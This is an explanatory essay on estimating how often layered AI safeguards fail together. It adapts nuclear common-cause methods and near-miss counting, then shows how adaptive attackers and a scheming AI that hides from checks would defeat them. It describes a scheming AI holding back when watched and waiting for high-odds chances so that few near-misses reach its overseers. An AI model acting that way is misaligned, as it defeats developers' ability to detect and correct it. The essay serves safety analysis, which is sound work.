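# Why adaptive adversaries and deceptive AI undermine frequency-based estimates of dependence between safeguards

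## How dependence between safeguards is estimated from failures and near-misses

Companies that deploy AI systems seldom rely on a single safeguard (a measure meant to stop or detect a harmful act). The developer of a chatbot that could give dangerous chemistry advice may train it to refuse harmful requests, filter both requests and answers, and have staff review suspicious conversations. An AI agent (a model that acts, for instance by running code or sending messages) may work under an automated monitor, with a person approving the riskier steps. A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful attempts that it fails to stop. A joint failure is an attempt that every safeguard fails to stop, and companies use several safeguards to make joint failures rare.

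How rarely safeguards fail together depends on their dependence, the degree to which the failure of one changes the probability that another fails. Nuclear engineers have studied this since the 1970s, because redundant pumps and breakers that should fail separately sometimes fail together. They usually use frequency-based estimates, counting how often an event, or a partial version of it, has happened and inferring its probability from the count. It is less clear that this method works for AI systems, where failures can come from a person looking for a way past the safeguards, or possibly from an AI system that conceals what it is doing.

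### Why the miss rates do not simply multiply

Suppose safeguards A and B each miss 5% of harmful attempts. It is tempting to multiply, get 0.25%, and expect one joint failure in 400 attempts. The product rule of probability is a little different:

P(A and B both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

The last factor equals B's ordinary miss rate only when A's failure doesn't change the probability that B fails. The joint failure rate is 5%, twenty times the naive figure, if every attempt that gets past A also gets past B, and zero if the two safeguards have no blind spot in common. The two miss rates alone are consistent with any joint rate in that range, so estimating it requires looking at what happened to individual attempts.

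Here is an invented log of 1,000 harmful attempts.

| | B missed | B stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| A stopped | 45 | 905 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 50 fewer than 1,000: 950 | 1,000 |

The log is idealised because both safeguards examined every attempt, even those the other had already stopped, and someone later identified every harmful attempt, including the five that neither caught.

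The log has 5 joint failures, compared with the 2.5 expected if the safeguards were independent. B missed 10% of the 50 attempts that got past A, double its usual rate. This suggests dependence, but five joint failures are too few to establish it. The exact 95% interval for the joint failure rate is about 0.16% to 1.16%, which includes the 0.25% expected under independence. Two independent safeguards with these miss rates would produce five or more joint failures in a thousand attempts about 11% of the time. The true rate could also be more than four times the rate expected under independence. Ten thousand attempts in the same proportions would narrow the interval to roughly 0.37% to 0.66%, but few developers have that many genuine harmful attempts with known outcomes.

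Safeguards can be dependent without any physical link between them. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attempts are hard, for example because they are in a language that was scarce in both filters' training data. Each safeguard misses 20 of those 100 and 30 of the other 900, and the two fail independently within each group. The expected number of joint failures is then 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 among the hard attempts and 900 × (1/30)² = 1 among the rest, for a total of 5, which matches the log. All of the dependence arises because the same attempts are difficult for both safeguards (in statistical terms, their miss rates covary across kinds of attempt).

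Software engineers met this problem when they tried to improve reliability by having separate teams write versions of the same program. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) describe a program's failure set as all the inputs it handles wrongly. An input in this set always causes a failure, and the only randomness is in which inputs the program receives. Two versions fail together when they receive an input that is in both failure sets. In their survey, they found clear evidence that a second version brings some gain in reliability, but no agreement on how much and no support for assuming that versions fail independently. Software safeguards also have failure sets, which can overlap even when different people built the safeguards.

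### The beta factor and the alpha factors

Engineers often summarise dependence in one number. A common-cause failure is the failure of several components through one shared cause, and the beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes which disable all the redundant components together. If each of two safeguards has miss rate p, a joint failure can arise through a shared cause, with probability βp, or through two separate misses that happen to coincide. Treating the separate misses as independent gives

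joint failure rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.05 and an observed joint failure rate of 0.005, the equation reduces to β² + 18β − 1 = 0, so β is about 0.055. By this estimate, a shared cause accounts for about 2.8 of the 5 joint failures and coincidence for the other 2.2.

Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, credit the beta factor to Fleming and note that it is still the default common-cause model in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment. They put typical values at 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher where components share an environment, a design or maintenance. The β estimated from the invented log falls in the middle of that range, but it is as uncertain as the log's joint failure rate. With the miss rates held at 5%, the upper end of the interval on joint failures gives a β of 0.20, while the lower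 end is below what independence predicts and so implies no common cause at all. In practice engineers often have no joint failures to fit, and IEC 61508 lets them derive β from a scored checklist on design and maintenance, which makes it an expert judgement even though it looks like a measurement.

A single β also does not determine how often three or more safeguards fail together. In one of the models that Lagos and Ávila compare, a shared shock disables every component. In another, a shock reaches every component, but each one fails or survives independently. Both models can be set so that 5% of a component's failures also take out any given partner, in which case data on pairs cannot distinguish them. With three components, however, the first model implies that 5% of a component's failures take out both partners, and the second implies 0.25%.

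The alpha-factor model is meant for this situation. Instead of one fraction, analysts record how many components fail together in each event. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, uses it in its own plant models and explains it in its handbook for assessing reactor events. For a group of m components, α₁ is the share of failure events that involve exactly one component, α₂ the share that involve exactly two, and so on up to αₘ. In the invented log, 95 attempts got past at least one safeguard, 90 of them past one and 5 past both, so α₁ is 0.947 and α₂ is 0.053. For three components, any one of which would be enough to prevent harm, the NRC formula is

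joint failure rate = (α₁p)³ + (3/2)(α₁p)(α₂p) + α₃p

The terms cover three separate failures, one separate failure plus two that share a cause, and three failures from a single cause. With invented values of p = 0.05, α₁ = 0.95, α₂ = 0.03 and α₃ = 0.02, the joint failure rate is about 0.12%, roughly ten times what it would be under independence. The α₃ term contributes more than four fifths of that rate.

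This is awkward, because α₃ is the parameter with the least data behind it. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, describe the usual position: a large body of data on how often single components fail, a much smaller one on joint failures, and counts that are frequently zero for events involving many components. A zero count cannot be taken at face value, since it would make the worst event impossible. Analysts therefore combine the counts with a prior, a statement of what they expected before seeing the data. The estimate becomes

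αⱼ = (nⱼ + s·tⱼ) / (N + s)

where nⱼ is the number of events in which j components failed, N is the number of all failure events, tⱼ is the value expected beforehand and s is the number of observations that the expectation counts for.

Troffaes and colleagues consider a system with four redundant components and 36 recorded failure events, of which 35 involved one component, one involved two, and none involved three or four. With a prior based on an analyst's expectations, the estimated share of events in which all four fail is 0.001. With a prior that treats all four outcomes as equally likely, the same data give 0.025, more than twenty times as high. They call this variation "somewhat alarming" and propose using a range of priors and reporting upper and lower values. This is more honest than reporting a single estimate, but it doesn't make up for the lack of data on three or four components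 failing together.

Dependence is even harder to estimate when the safeguards rely on software. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) write that the nuclear field has no consensus method for modelling the reliability of software in digital plant systems. They describe industry guidance from 2021 under which analysts skip the estimate, assume with probability 1 that a software fault disables the entire system, and calculate how much the risk to the plant rises. They object that this deliberately pessimistic assumption can hide real safety gains, and they propose a quantitative method instead.

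### Using near-misses when joint failures are too rare to count

A well-protected system may run for years without a joint failure, but it will usually have near-misses, which are recorded attempts that got past at least one safeguard and were stopped by another. An analyst weights each near-miss by the estimated chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. The sum of these weights is an estimate of how many joint failures a record of that length should contain on average.

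If the invented log included a third safeguard, C, that stopped all five attempts that got past A and B, it would contain no joint failures and five serious near-misses. If C normally misses 5% of attempts, each near-miss gets a weight of 0.05, and the estimate is 0.25 joint failures per thousand attempts. But attempts that have beaten two safeguards are probably harder to stop than average. If C misses 20% of these, the estimate rises to 1 per thousand. The five near-misses give little basis for distinguishing between these miss rates, since stopping five out of five is compatible, at the 95% level, with a miss rate for C of up to 52%. Counting near-misses replaces a rare event with a more common one, but the weights still have to account for the dependence between the safeguards.

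The best-developed example is the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program, where "precursor" means a near-miss on the way to damage of the reactor core. A review committee had recommended in 1978 that regulators make more use of operating experience, and the programme began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes the early analyses. Analysts drew event trees, which begin with a disturbance such as a loss of outside power and branch at every safety function according to whether it works. They placed each real event on the tree, estimated the probability of each further failure from how often the equipment had failed when called on, and allowed for the chance that operators would correct the problem. From this they calculated the probability that the event would have ended in core damage.

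The analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports for 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, from which they estimated the frequency of severe core damage at 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor-year. They found 58 more for 1980 and 1981, and the estimate fell to 1.6 in 10,000. Precursors were no rarer, but Sattison writes that they had become less serious because of more reliable systems, additional protective features and weaker coupling between the failures within each event.

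The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally defines a precursor as an event with a core-damage probability of at least one in a million, and a significant precursor as one with a probability of at least one in a thousand. Several significant precursors were common-cause failures. At the Salem 1 reactor in February 1983, both breakers that should have responded to an automatic shutdown signal stayed closed because their latch mechanisms were binding. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later, and the same thing happened three days afterwards. The event's estimated core-damage probability was 5 in 1,000. At Browns Ferry in 1975, an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks around a wall seal set fire to the cables. The fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems. The core survived, but the event's estimated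 core-damage probability was 0.4.

The Salem case also shows why choosing the weights takes care. Analysts who treated the two breakers as independent would have thought the event almost impossible before it happened, but a binding latch in one breaker is evidence about the condition of the other. Under NRC guidance on these retrospective assessments, analysts adjust the common-cause probability whenever the deficiency behind a failure could have affected all the redundant components. According to the guidance, this adjustment often makes up a substantial part of the assessed risk.

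### Three assumptions behind the estimates

Estimates of dependence based on past failures and near-misses apply to the future only if the mix of attacks stays stable, near-misses are recorded regardless of how they were likely to end, and nobody chooses which shared causes of failure occur.

The attack mix is the share of each type among the attacks that reach the safeguards. In the invented log, a tenth of the attempts were hard. If all of them had been hard, each safeguard would have missed 20% and the joint failure rate would have been 4%, eight times the rate in the log, with no change to either safeguard. Littlewood and colleagues argue that a software reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that methods for predicting failures are "essentially sophisticated forms of extrapolation". Testing helps only when the test cases arrive in the same proportions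 as in later use. A process whose probabilities change over time is called non-stationary, and its past frequencies may not hold in the future.

Near-miss estimates are also too low if the attempts most likely to defeat the remaining safeguards are the least likely to leave a trace. The weights then add up to too little, and collecting more of the harmless near-misses does not correct the error. Nuclear regulators were unusually well placed to get a complete record. American law requires plants to report failures of safety functions, the NRC keeps resident inspectors at every plant, penalties are severe, and Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". But the NRC notes that plants do not usually file a report when one of several parallel sets of equipment fails, so analysts can miss two such failures that overlapped in time. Analysts know where this gap is and partly fill it from inspection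 reports.

The binding latch at Salem and the engineer's candle, which disabled the cooling systems, were both accidental shared causes of failure. A beta factor of 5% summarises how often such causes arise through accidents of design, maintenance and environment, but it does not limit how often someone who had found one would use it. The precursor programme does not test the method against deliberate acts either, since the NRC excludes security-related reports from it.

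Adaptive adversaries and deceptive AI may both violate these assumptions. An adaptive adversary learns about the safeguards and changes the attack accordingly. Such an attacker can abandon what fails and repeat what works, which changes the mix of attacks, and can search for one technique that gets past several safeguards at once. Many attackers don't adapt in this way. Someone who copies a trick from a forum, tries it once and gives up probably fits the frequency-based assumptions well enough, so the nuclear methods may be adequate for a system that faces mostly such attackers.

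The other source of attempts is the AI system itself, if it is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals its developers do not want and behaves well while it expects to be checked. It may know a good deal about the safeguards without probing them, and it could hold back whenever it expected to be caught. Its developers would then have few or no near-misses to analyze, and could not tell from the log alone whether the system was harmless or waiting for a better opportunity.

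## How an adversary's choice of attack changes the rate of joint failure

When an adaptive adversary changes the mix of attacks, it changes each safeguard's miss rate and how much the misses coincide. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) gives a formula that separates these two effects. The paper discusses intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of a break-in, but the formula holds for any two safeguards that examine the same attempts.

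### From one attack to an average over attacks

Safeguard A misses a specific attack x with probability θA(x), and safeguard B misses it with probability θB(x). These probabilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 because the outcome also depends on circumstances. A detector may catch an attack on a quiet network and miss it on a busy one. Littlewood and Strigini treat any circumstance that affects both safeguards as part of x, so if traffic affects both, the same exploit under heavy and light traffic counts as two attacks. They assume, as an idealisation, that x includes every such circumstance. The safeguards then fail independently for any given x, so the probability that both miss it is θA(x) × θB(x).

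The defender doesn't know which attack will come next. If P(x) is the probability that it will be x, A's ordinary miss rate is the average of θA over all attacks, weighted by how likely each one is:

QA = Σ P(x) θA(x)

B's miss rate, QB, is the same sum with θB. The joint failure rate is the weighted average of the product:

P(A and B both miss) = Σ P(x) θA(x) θB(x)

To compare this with QA × QB, write each probability as its average plus a deviation, so that θA(x) = QA + dA(x) and θB(x) = QB + dB(x). Multiplying them gives

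θA(x) θB(x) = QA·QB + QA·dB(x) + QB·dA(x) + dA(x)·dB(x)

Deviations from an average sum to zero when weighted in the same way, so the two middle terms vanish from the total, leaving

P(A and B both miss) = QA·QB + Σ P(x) dA(x) dB(x)

The last sum is the covariance of θA and θB over the attack mix. It is positive if B tends to miss the attacks that A tends to miss, and negative if each safeguard is strong where the other is weak. In the invented log of 1,000 attempts it was 0.0025, equal to the product of the miss rates, which is why the log had twice as many joint failures as we would expect if the safeguards failed independently.

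The model behind the formula comes from research on software in which separate teams write versions of the same program. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, defined an input's difficulty as the proportion of all the programs the teams might have written that would fail on it. In their model, both teams face the same difficulties, so dA(x) and dB(x) are identical and the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative. Even teams that never communicate will therefore produce programs that tend to fail together, unless every input is equally hard. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, credits Hughes with a similar model for hardware, in which harsh operating conditions take the place of difficult inputs.

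In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) let the teams use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one team and easy for the other. The covariance can then be negative, in which case two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. They found a positive correlation in data from one programming experiment and a negative one in another, though Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case "rather a contrived one".

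Littlewood and colleagues also give an example with five possible inputs. One of them arrives 99% of the time and never causes a failure. The average program fails on 0.58% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs. In the model, they fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. That figure still depends on how often the hard inputs arrive. The hardest of the five arrives less than once in 200 times, and if it were the only input, two programs would fail together 49% of the time.

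Physics and the operators' routines determine which inputs arrive in a power station, but in security the attack population "is under the control of attackers", as Littlewood and Strigini remark. The attack distribution P(x) appears in both miss rates and in the covariance, so all three can change while the safeguards stay the same. The dependence between two filters is therefore a property of both the filters and the attack mix, and a figure for it means little without the mix that produced it.

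Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with the internet's thirteen root name servers, which direct requests for web addresses. Floods and hardware faults at separate sites would be nearly independent, so the chance of losing all thirteen that way is negligible. But an attacker who commandeers enough computers to overwhelm one server may be able to overwhelm them all. Popov (2017), in *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks*, modelled industrial protection software that runs in two different versions. Reliability could be more than ten times worse when attackers synchronised their attacks on the two versions than when the attacks were independent.

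### A record that looks better than independence

Suppose attacks on an AI system come in three types. Type one might be a blunt request for forbidden information, type two a request spread over a long conversation, and type three a request in an obscure cipher. Safeguard A reads single messages, and safeguard B reads whole conversations. Within each type, the two safeguards fail independently. The figures are invented.

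| | Type one | Type two | Type three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past attacks | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| A misses | 2% | 30% | 50% |
| B misses | 30% | 2% | 50% |
| Both miss | 0.6% | 0.6% | 25% |

A's overall miss rate is 0.49 × 0.02 + 0.49 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.50, or 16.7%, and B's is the same. If they failed independently, the joint failure rate would be 2.8%. The actual rate is 0.49 × 0.006 + 0.49 × 0.006 + 0.02 × 0.25, or 1.1%, so the covariance is about −0.017. This is a good result for the developer, because each safeguard catches most of the attacks that the other misses. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing for this pattern, which they call tailored diversity.

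Now suppose an attacker sends only type three. The joint failure rate rises to 25%, about 23 times the recorded rate, though neither safeguard has become weaker. Even an analyst who distrusted the favourable record and assumed the worst possible dependence would have set the upper limit at 16.7%, the miss rate of each safeguard alone. That limit was too low because the miss rate was also an average over the old mix of types.

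The correlation between the two safeguards' misses is of little use in predicting this. The next table shows what happens as type three's share grows and the other two types split the remainder equally.

| Share of type three | Each safeguard misses | Both miss | Expected if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.7% | 1.1% | 2.8% | −0.12 |
| 17% | 21.8% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0.00 |
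| 50% | 33.0% | 12.8% | 10.9% | +0.09 |
| 100% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.00 |

A developer who tracked only the correlation would see it rise slightly above zero and then fall back to zero. By the end the safeguards would look independent, which developers usually take as good news, even though joint failures had become 23 times as common. A correlation coefficient compares joint failures with the number expected by chance given the two miss rates, and that number rose because the miss rates tripled. The joint failure rate for each type of attack is a better measure to track.

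The old record did contain a clue, because about 20 of its 1,000 attempts would be of type three, and those would account for 5 of the 11 joint failures. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini urge testers to report results by category of attack, and they complain that published evaluations of intrusion detectors often give only averages. Sorting the log by category helps if the developer has thought of the right categories and has enough data in each. Twenty attempts are too few for a precise estimate, since five joint failures among them give a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 49% for the true rate.

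Attackers can find the weak spot without seeing the log. An attacker who picked among the three types at random would first succeed after about eleven attempts on average, and about 95% of first successes would come from type three. The attacker would then have little reason to try another type. This assumes that attempts take few resources, that the attacker can tell which ones worked, and that the developer doesn't close the account after the first few failures. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same change in break-ins to computer systems, where intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it.

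An attacker can raise the joint failure rate above 25% if each safeguard always misses the same messages. Suppose that a quarter of all type-three messages always get past both safeguards, a quarter always get past A only, a quarter past B only, and the rest past neither. Each safeguard would still miss 50% of type-three messages, the joint failure rate would still be 25%, and the correlation would still be zero. But an attacker who found one message that got past both safeguards could send it again and succeed every time. Littlewood and Strigini's version of the formula for types of attack allows for differences between messages of the same type by including a covariance within each type as well as the variation between types, but in this case that covariance is zero even though the attacker gains by repeating the message.

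There are also reasons the mix of attacks might not change. Type three may have been rare because ciphers take effort or produce less useful answers. If the drawbacks of switching outweigh the gains, most attackers won't switch, and the old frequencies may remain a good guide for some time. The formula gives the consequences of a new mix but doesn't predict when the mix will change.

For ordinary changes of environment, Littlewood's remedy is to keep the components' failure rates in each environment and substitute new probabilities for the environments, for example from direct observation of the new setting. This is possible because the calculation keeps the two separate. A company that launches its chatbot in another country could sample the requests there and recalculate. An adversary's next mix of requests is harder to sample, because the attacker may choose it only after seeing how the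 safeguards respond.

### When the estimate itself influences the attack

Attackers may also respond to the risk estimate. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) criticised the use of probabilistic risk assessment, the family of engineering methods that includes the nuclear precursor programme, to set priorities against terrorism. In their first example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns the ranking and avoids the top two, expecting the defender to be ready for them, and the bottom two, which seem unlikely to work. The attacker therefore chooses the middle one. The ranking is self-defeating because the attacks ranked most likely now have a probability of zero. A different ranking would also have been wrong, because the attacker would have responded to it with a different choice.

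A ranking can also be self-fulfilling. In Brown and Cox's second example, an attacker with little idea of what will work attempts whatever the defender's assessment rates as most likely to succeed. The top-ranked attack is then always the one that happens, so, as they point out, a ranking from a random number generator would be just as accurate. The defender might have a perfect record of prediction without having known anything about the attacker's options.

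The same list from the experts could be completely right in one example and completely wrong in the other, because its accuracy depends on the attacker's decision rule, which isn't in the list or the data behind it.

Something similar could happen with the three types of attack on the AI system. In 1,000 past attempts, types one and two would each have produced about 157 misses by one safeguard or the other, and type three only 20. A developer who ranked the types by recorded misses would work on type three last. An attacker who saw the ranking could infer this and try type three first.

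Keeping the estimates secret solves only part of the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who can carry out only one of two attacks, for example on a northern or a southern port. Both sides initially believe that an attack would have a 30% chance of success at the northern port and a 60% chance at the southern port. A conventional analysis therefore predicts with certainty that the attacker will choose the southern port. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether the southern attack would work. There is a 40% chance that it would not, in which case the attacker turns north, so the probability of a northern attack is 40% instead of zero. If the attacker can investigate both ports, and prefers the northern one when both attacks would work, the probabilities become 30% for the north, 42% for the south and 28% for no attack.

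The defender's beliefs about the ports are the same in all three cases, but the probabilities of attack differ because the attacker's opportunities for research differ. A defender who doesn't know those opportunities has a range of possible probabilities, and the best way to spread the defences may change across that range. Brown and Cox consider the attacker who can investigate both ports the least dangerous, because that attacker sometimes gives up. Their figures seem to contradict this. Every attack this attacker makes succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% for an attacker who does no research.

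They also show how a defender with plenty of data can draw the wrong conclusion without knowing who carried out the attacks. The next table uses their hypothetical counts, with the two attack methods relabelled K and L.

| Successful attacks | Method K | Method L |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

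Both groups of attackers succeed more often with L than with K. K has the higher overall success rate only because the elite group has mostly used it. A defender who sees only the bottom row will conclude that K is the greater danger and strengthen the defences against it. If the new defences push everyone towards L, and each group keeps its recorded success rate with L, the overall share of successful attacks rises from 29% to 49%. The size of the increase is doubtful because the 91% is based on only eleven attacks, but the example depends only on there being an increase.

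The circumstances x in the covariance formula should include the attacker's skill. Even if a developer carefully sorts logged attempts by technique, the log can still mislead if it groups people who copied a prompt from a website with people who spent a month preparing one.

### Whether probability applies to deliberate attacks

Littlewood and Strigini think probability still applies to deliberate attacks. Some security specialists use examples like these to argue that it doesn't, because attackers know what they are doing and so there is nothing random to measure. Littlewood and Strigini think this confuses how a failure comes about with how failures arrive over time. They compare it with an old dispute about software. The set of inputs that make a program fail is fixed, but its failures look random to the user because nobody knows which input will come next. Similarly, "deliberate" describes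 only the mechanism of an attack. The system's owner does not know who will attack, with what, or when, and the attacker is uncertain about the system.

For one-off events, they use probability in its Bayesian sense, as a strength of belief. They argue that anyone who declares a system "sufficiently secure" has already judged how likely a breach is, and that stating this judgement as a probability lets others examine its assumptions.

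Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the US Department of Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism risk after a National Research Council committee recommended treating terrorists as intelligent opponents who watch American defences and choose accordingly. Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt. They propose estimating probabilities from current defences and what is known about terrorists' motives and capabilities, then reassessing them when the defences change. They write that "all probabilities are conditional on our current state of knowledge", and see no fundamental difference in this respect between terrorism and natural hazards.

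Describing a probability without numbers can conceal disagreement. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department had understood something much lower. When Kent asked the other authors what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour to 80 to 20 against.

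Brown and Cox's objection concerns the conditioning. Ezell responded in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. An analyst who sees only the bottom row of the table of methods K and L can condition on it perfectly and still recommend the wrong defence. Ezell also complained that their examples were toys. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. That is a fair reply to the claim of no fundamental difference, but it does not show how often real attackers behave like those in the examples. That question needs historical evidence, such as hijackings after airports began screening passengers.

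The two sides partly address different questions. Littlewood and Strigini, and Ezell and colleagues, argue convincingly that a defender can assign probabilities to deliberate attacks and is better off stating them. A frequency-based estimate also requires the mix of attacks to stay stable.

The rate of joint failure is often stable when there are many attackers. Suppose a thousand people attack the AI system each month, and each independently has a 2% chance of choosing type three. The number of type-three attempts will usually lie between 11 and 29, and there will be about 11 joint failures. One month is then a good guide to the next. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this kind of predictability when they compare mass vandalism on computer networks with elections and shopping habits, which forecasters often predict well. If attackers' preferences change gradually, the regular reassessment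 that Ezell and colleagues recommend can track the change.

The number of attackers matters less here than whether they choose their attacks independently. If someone posts a working type-three prompt on a popular forum, hundreds of attackers may switch to it within days, and last month's frequencies will be of little use for predicting this month's.

Suppose instead that a single organisation makes all thousand attempts using one type of attack, and the defender believes there is a 2% chance that it will choose type three. The expected number of joint failures is still about 11, as for the crowd, but the actual number will almost certainly be different, with a 98% chance of about 6 and a 2% chance of about 250. The defender's probability is coherent, but the crowd's record provides no check on it, because this organisation chooses only once. If it has tested the safeguards beforehand, 2%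 may be far too low.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that for one-off attacks by hostile governments, statistical extrapolation "will be close to impossible". They also limit part of their argument to new kinds of intrusion, because the process changes after attackers discover a hole. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that it is next to impossible to tell whether a terrorist group knows about a particular defence and is adjusting to it, so they suggest showing decision-makers the reassessed risks alongside the baseline rather than replacing it. Under their method, the defender updates after the defences change, but the change that matters may be in the attacker's knowledge, and the defender may see no sign of it before the attack. A patient attacker can add to the difficulty by waiting for a day when an attack is likely to succeed.

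A long run of accurate predictions doesn't necessarily show that a method can predict change. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a crisis-warning system funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The system's targets were 80% accuracy and 70% precision, and the evaluators could come close to both with crude models that relied mainly on whether a country had been in conflict before. Such models miss every outbreak and every end of a conflict, which are the events a warning system is meant to predict. Similarly, an estimate of how often safeguards fail together could look accurate for as long as attackers kept to their old methods, and the developer would discover the problem only when they changed.

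Many AI developers probably face both kinds of attacker at once, and the many less capable attackers can hide the few capable ones. Suppose that 10,000 attempts arrive in the old mix, and one well-informed attacker adds ten attempts of type three, each with an independent 25% chance of getting past both safeguards. The attacker has a 94% chance of getting through at least once, but the expected joint failure rate rises only from 1.09% to 1.11%, far too little to notice in the log.

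## Why a strategic failure source leaves few near-misses

The well-informed attacker who sent ten type-three attempts would fail with seven or eight of them on average, and a careful developer might find those failures in the log. An attacker who could tell beforehand which attempts would work would leave fewer failures. Near-miss counting depends on failures that happen however likely they are to cause an accident. The latches at Salem stuck whether or not an operator was ready to shut the reactor down by hand, so another safeguard will catch many failures of that kind. A strategic actor, whether a person or an AI system, assesses the situation first and skips most of the attempts that would have ended as near-misses.

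### The patience rule

Brown and Cox describe an attacker whose chance of success varies from day to day and who attacks only when it reaches some threshold, t. Patient attackers set t close to 1. They succeed more often than impatient ones, but wait longer. Terrorism risk formulas usually include the probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs. Brown and Cox point out that this probability has no definite value until someone specifies t.

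Suppose an actor has 1,000 opportunities, with chances of success that range evenly from 0 to 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, every failed attempt counts as a near-miss and every successful one as a joint failure. The actor takes a share 1 − t of the opportunities, and the average chance of success among those is halfway between t and 1. This gives

joint failures = 1,000 × (1 − t) × (1 + t)/2

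near-misses = 1,000 × (1 − t) × (1 − t)/2

| Threshold t | Attempts | Near-misses | Joint failures | Joint failures per near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 125 | 375 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 95 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.05 | 9.95 | 199 |

A random fault corresponds to the first row. An analyst who has learned from random faults to expect one joint failure per near-miss would infer 5 joint failures from the 5 near-misses in the third row. There were 95, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 19. This factor is (1 + t)/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1.

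Patience also reduces joint failures, from 500 to 95, because the actor passes up 900 opportunities. But near-misses fall a hundredfold while joint failures fall only about fivefold, so a developer who tracks near-misses will think safety has improved far more than it has. If a single success would do most of the harm, the total number of joint failures matters less than whether the developer gets a warning before the first one. At t = 0.9, the first attempt succeeds 95% of the time, so a near-miss comes first in only one case in twenty.

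Better weights for near-misses are of limited help. An analyst who knew that a failed attempt had a 90% chance of success could count it as nine joint failures, since attempts with those odds succeed nine times for every failure. Weighting every near-miss this way gives the right total on average. But about half of the 95 joint failures come from attempts with better than a 95% chance of success, and those attempts leave only about one near-miss in total. The analyst would also have to know the odds of each failed attempt. In their reply to Ezell, Brown and Cox add that when an attacker can distinguish situations that look the same to the defender, the probability of attack may not even be definable in terms of the defender's information.

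### When waiting pays

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied governments that hold a cracked code, a spy or a double agent. Using such a resource risks revealing it, so they must decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important. He concluded that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large, because an opponent who is saving a surprise will have been predictable in smaller matters.

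Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret ways of breaking into computers. They define Persistence, P, as the probability that the method will still work in the next period if the attacker doesn't use it, and Stealth, S, as the same probability if the attacker does. The stakes, s, vary from one period to the next, and the attacker acts when they reach a threshold T. The value of the method is then

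V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

where G(T) is the average gain from each use and w discounts gains that come a period later. The attacker chooses the T that makes V largest.

In their main example, the stakes follow the roll of a die and w is 0.9. If Persistence is only 10% and using the method halves its chance of surviving, the attacker should act on any roll. If an unused method lasts forever and use halves its chance of surviving, the attacker should wait for a 4 or higher. If the six faces instead pay 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, most of the possible gain lies in rare events. The same formula then raises the threshold to a roll of 5, or to a 6 if a single use always destroys the method. The attacker therefore has more reason to wait when Stealth is low, Persistence is high and large stakes are rare.

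This threshold concerns what an attack would gain, whereas Brown and Cox's concerns its chance of success. Waiting for high stakes makes attempts rarer but not necessarily more successful. An actor who waits for both high stakes and good odds will make few attempts, and few of those will fail.

Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to real attacks, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. They estimate that Stuxnet had low Persistence, because it relied on four undiscovered software flaws that someone might have fixed at any time, and fairly good Stealth. This combination gave its makers reason to use it early. The cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because the estimates of Stealth and Persistence are based partly on how the attacks turned out.

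### Concealed and staged failures

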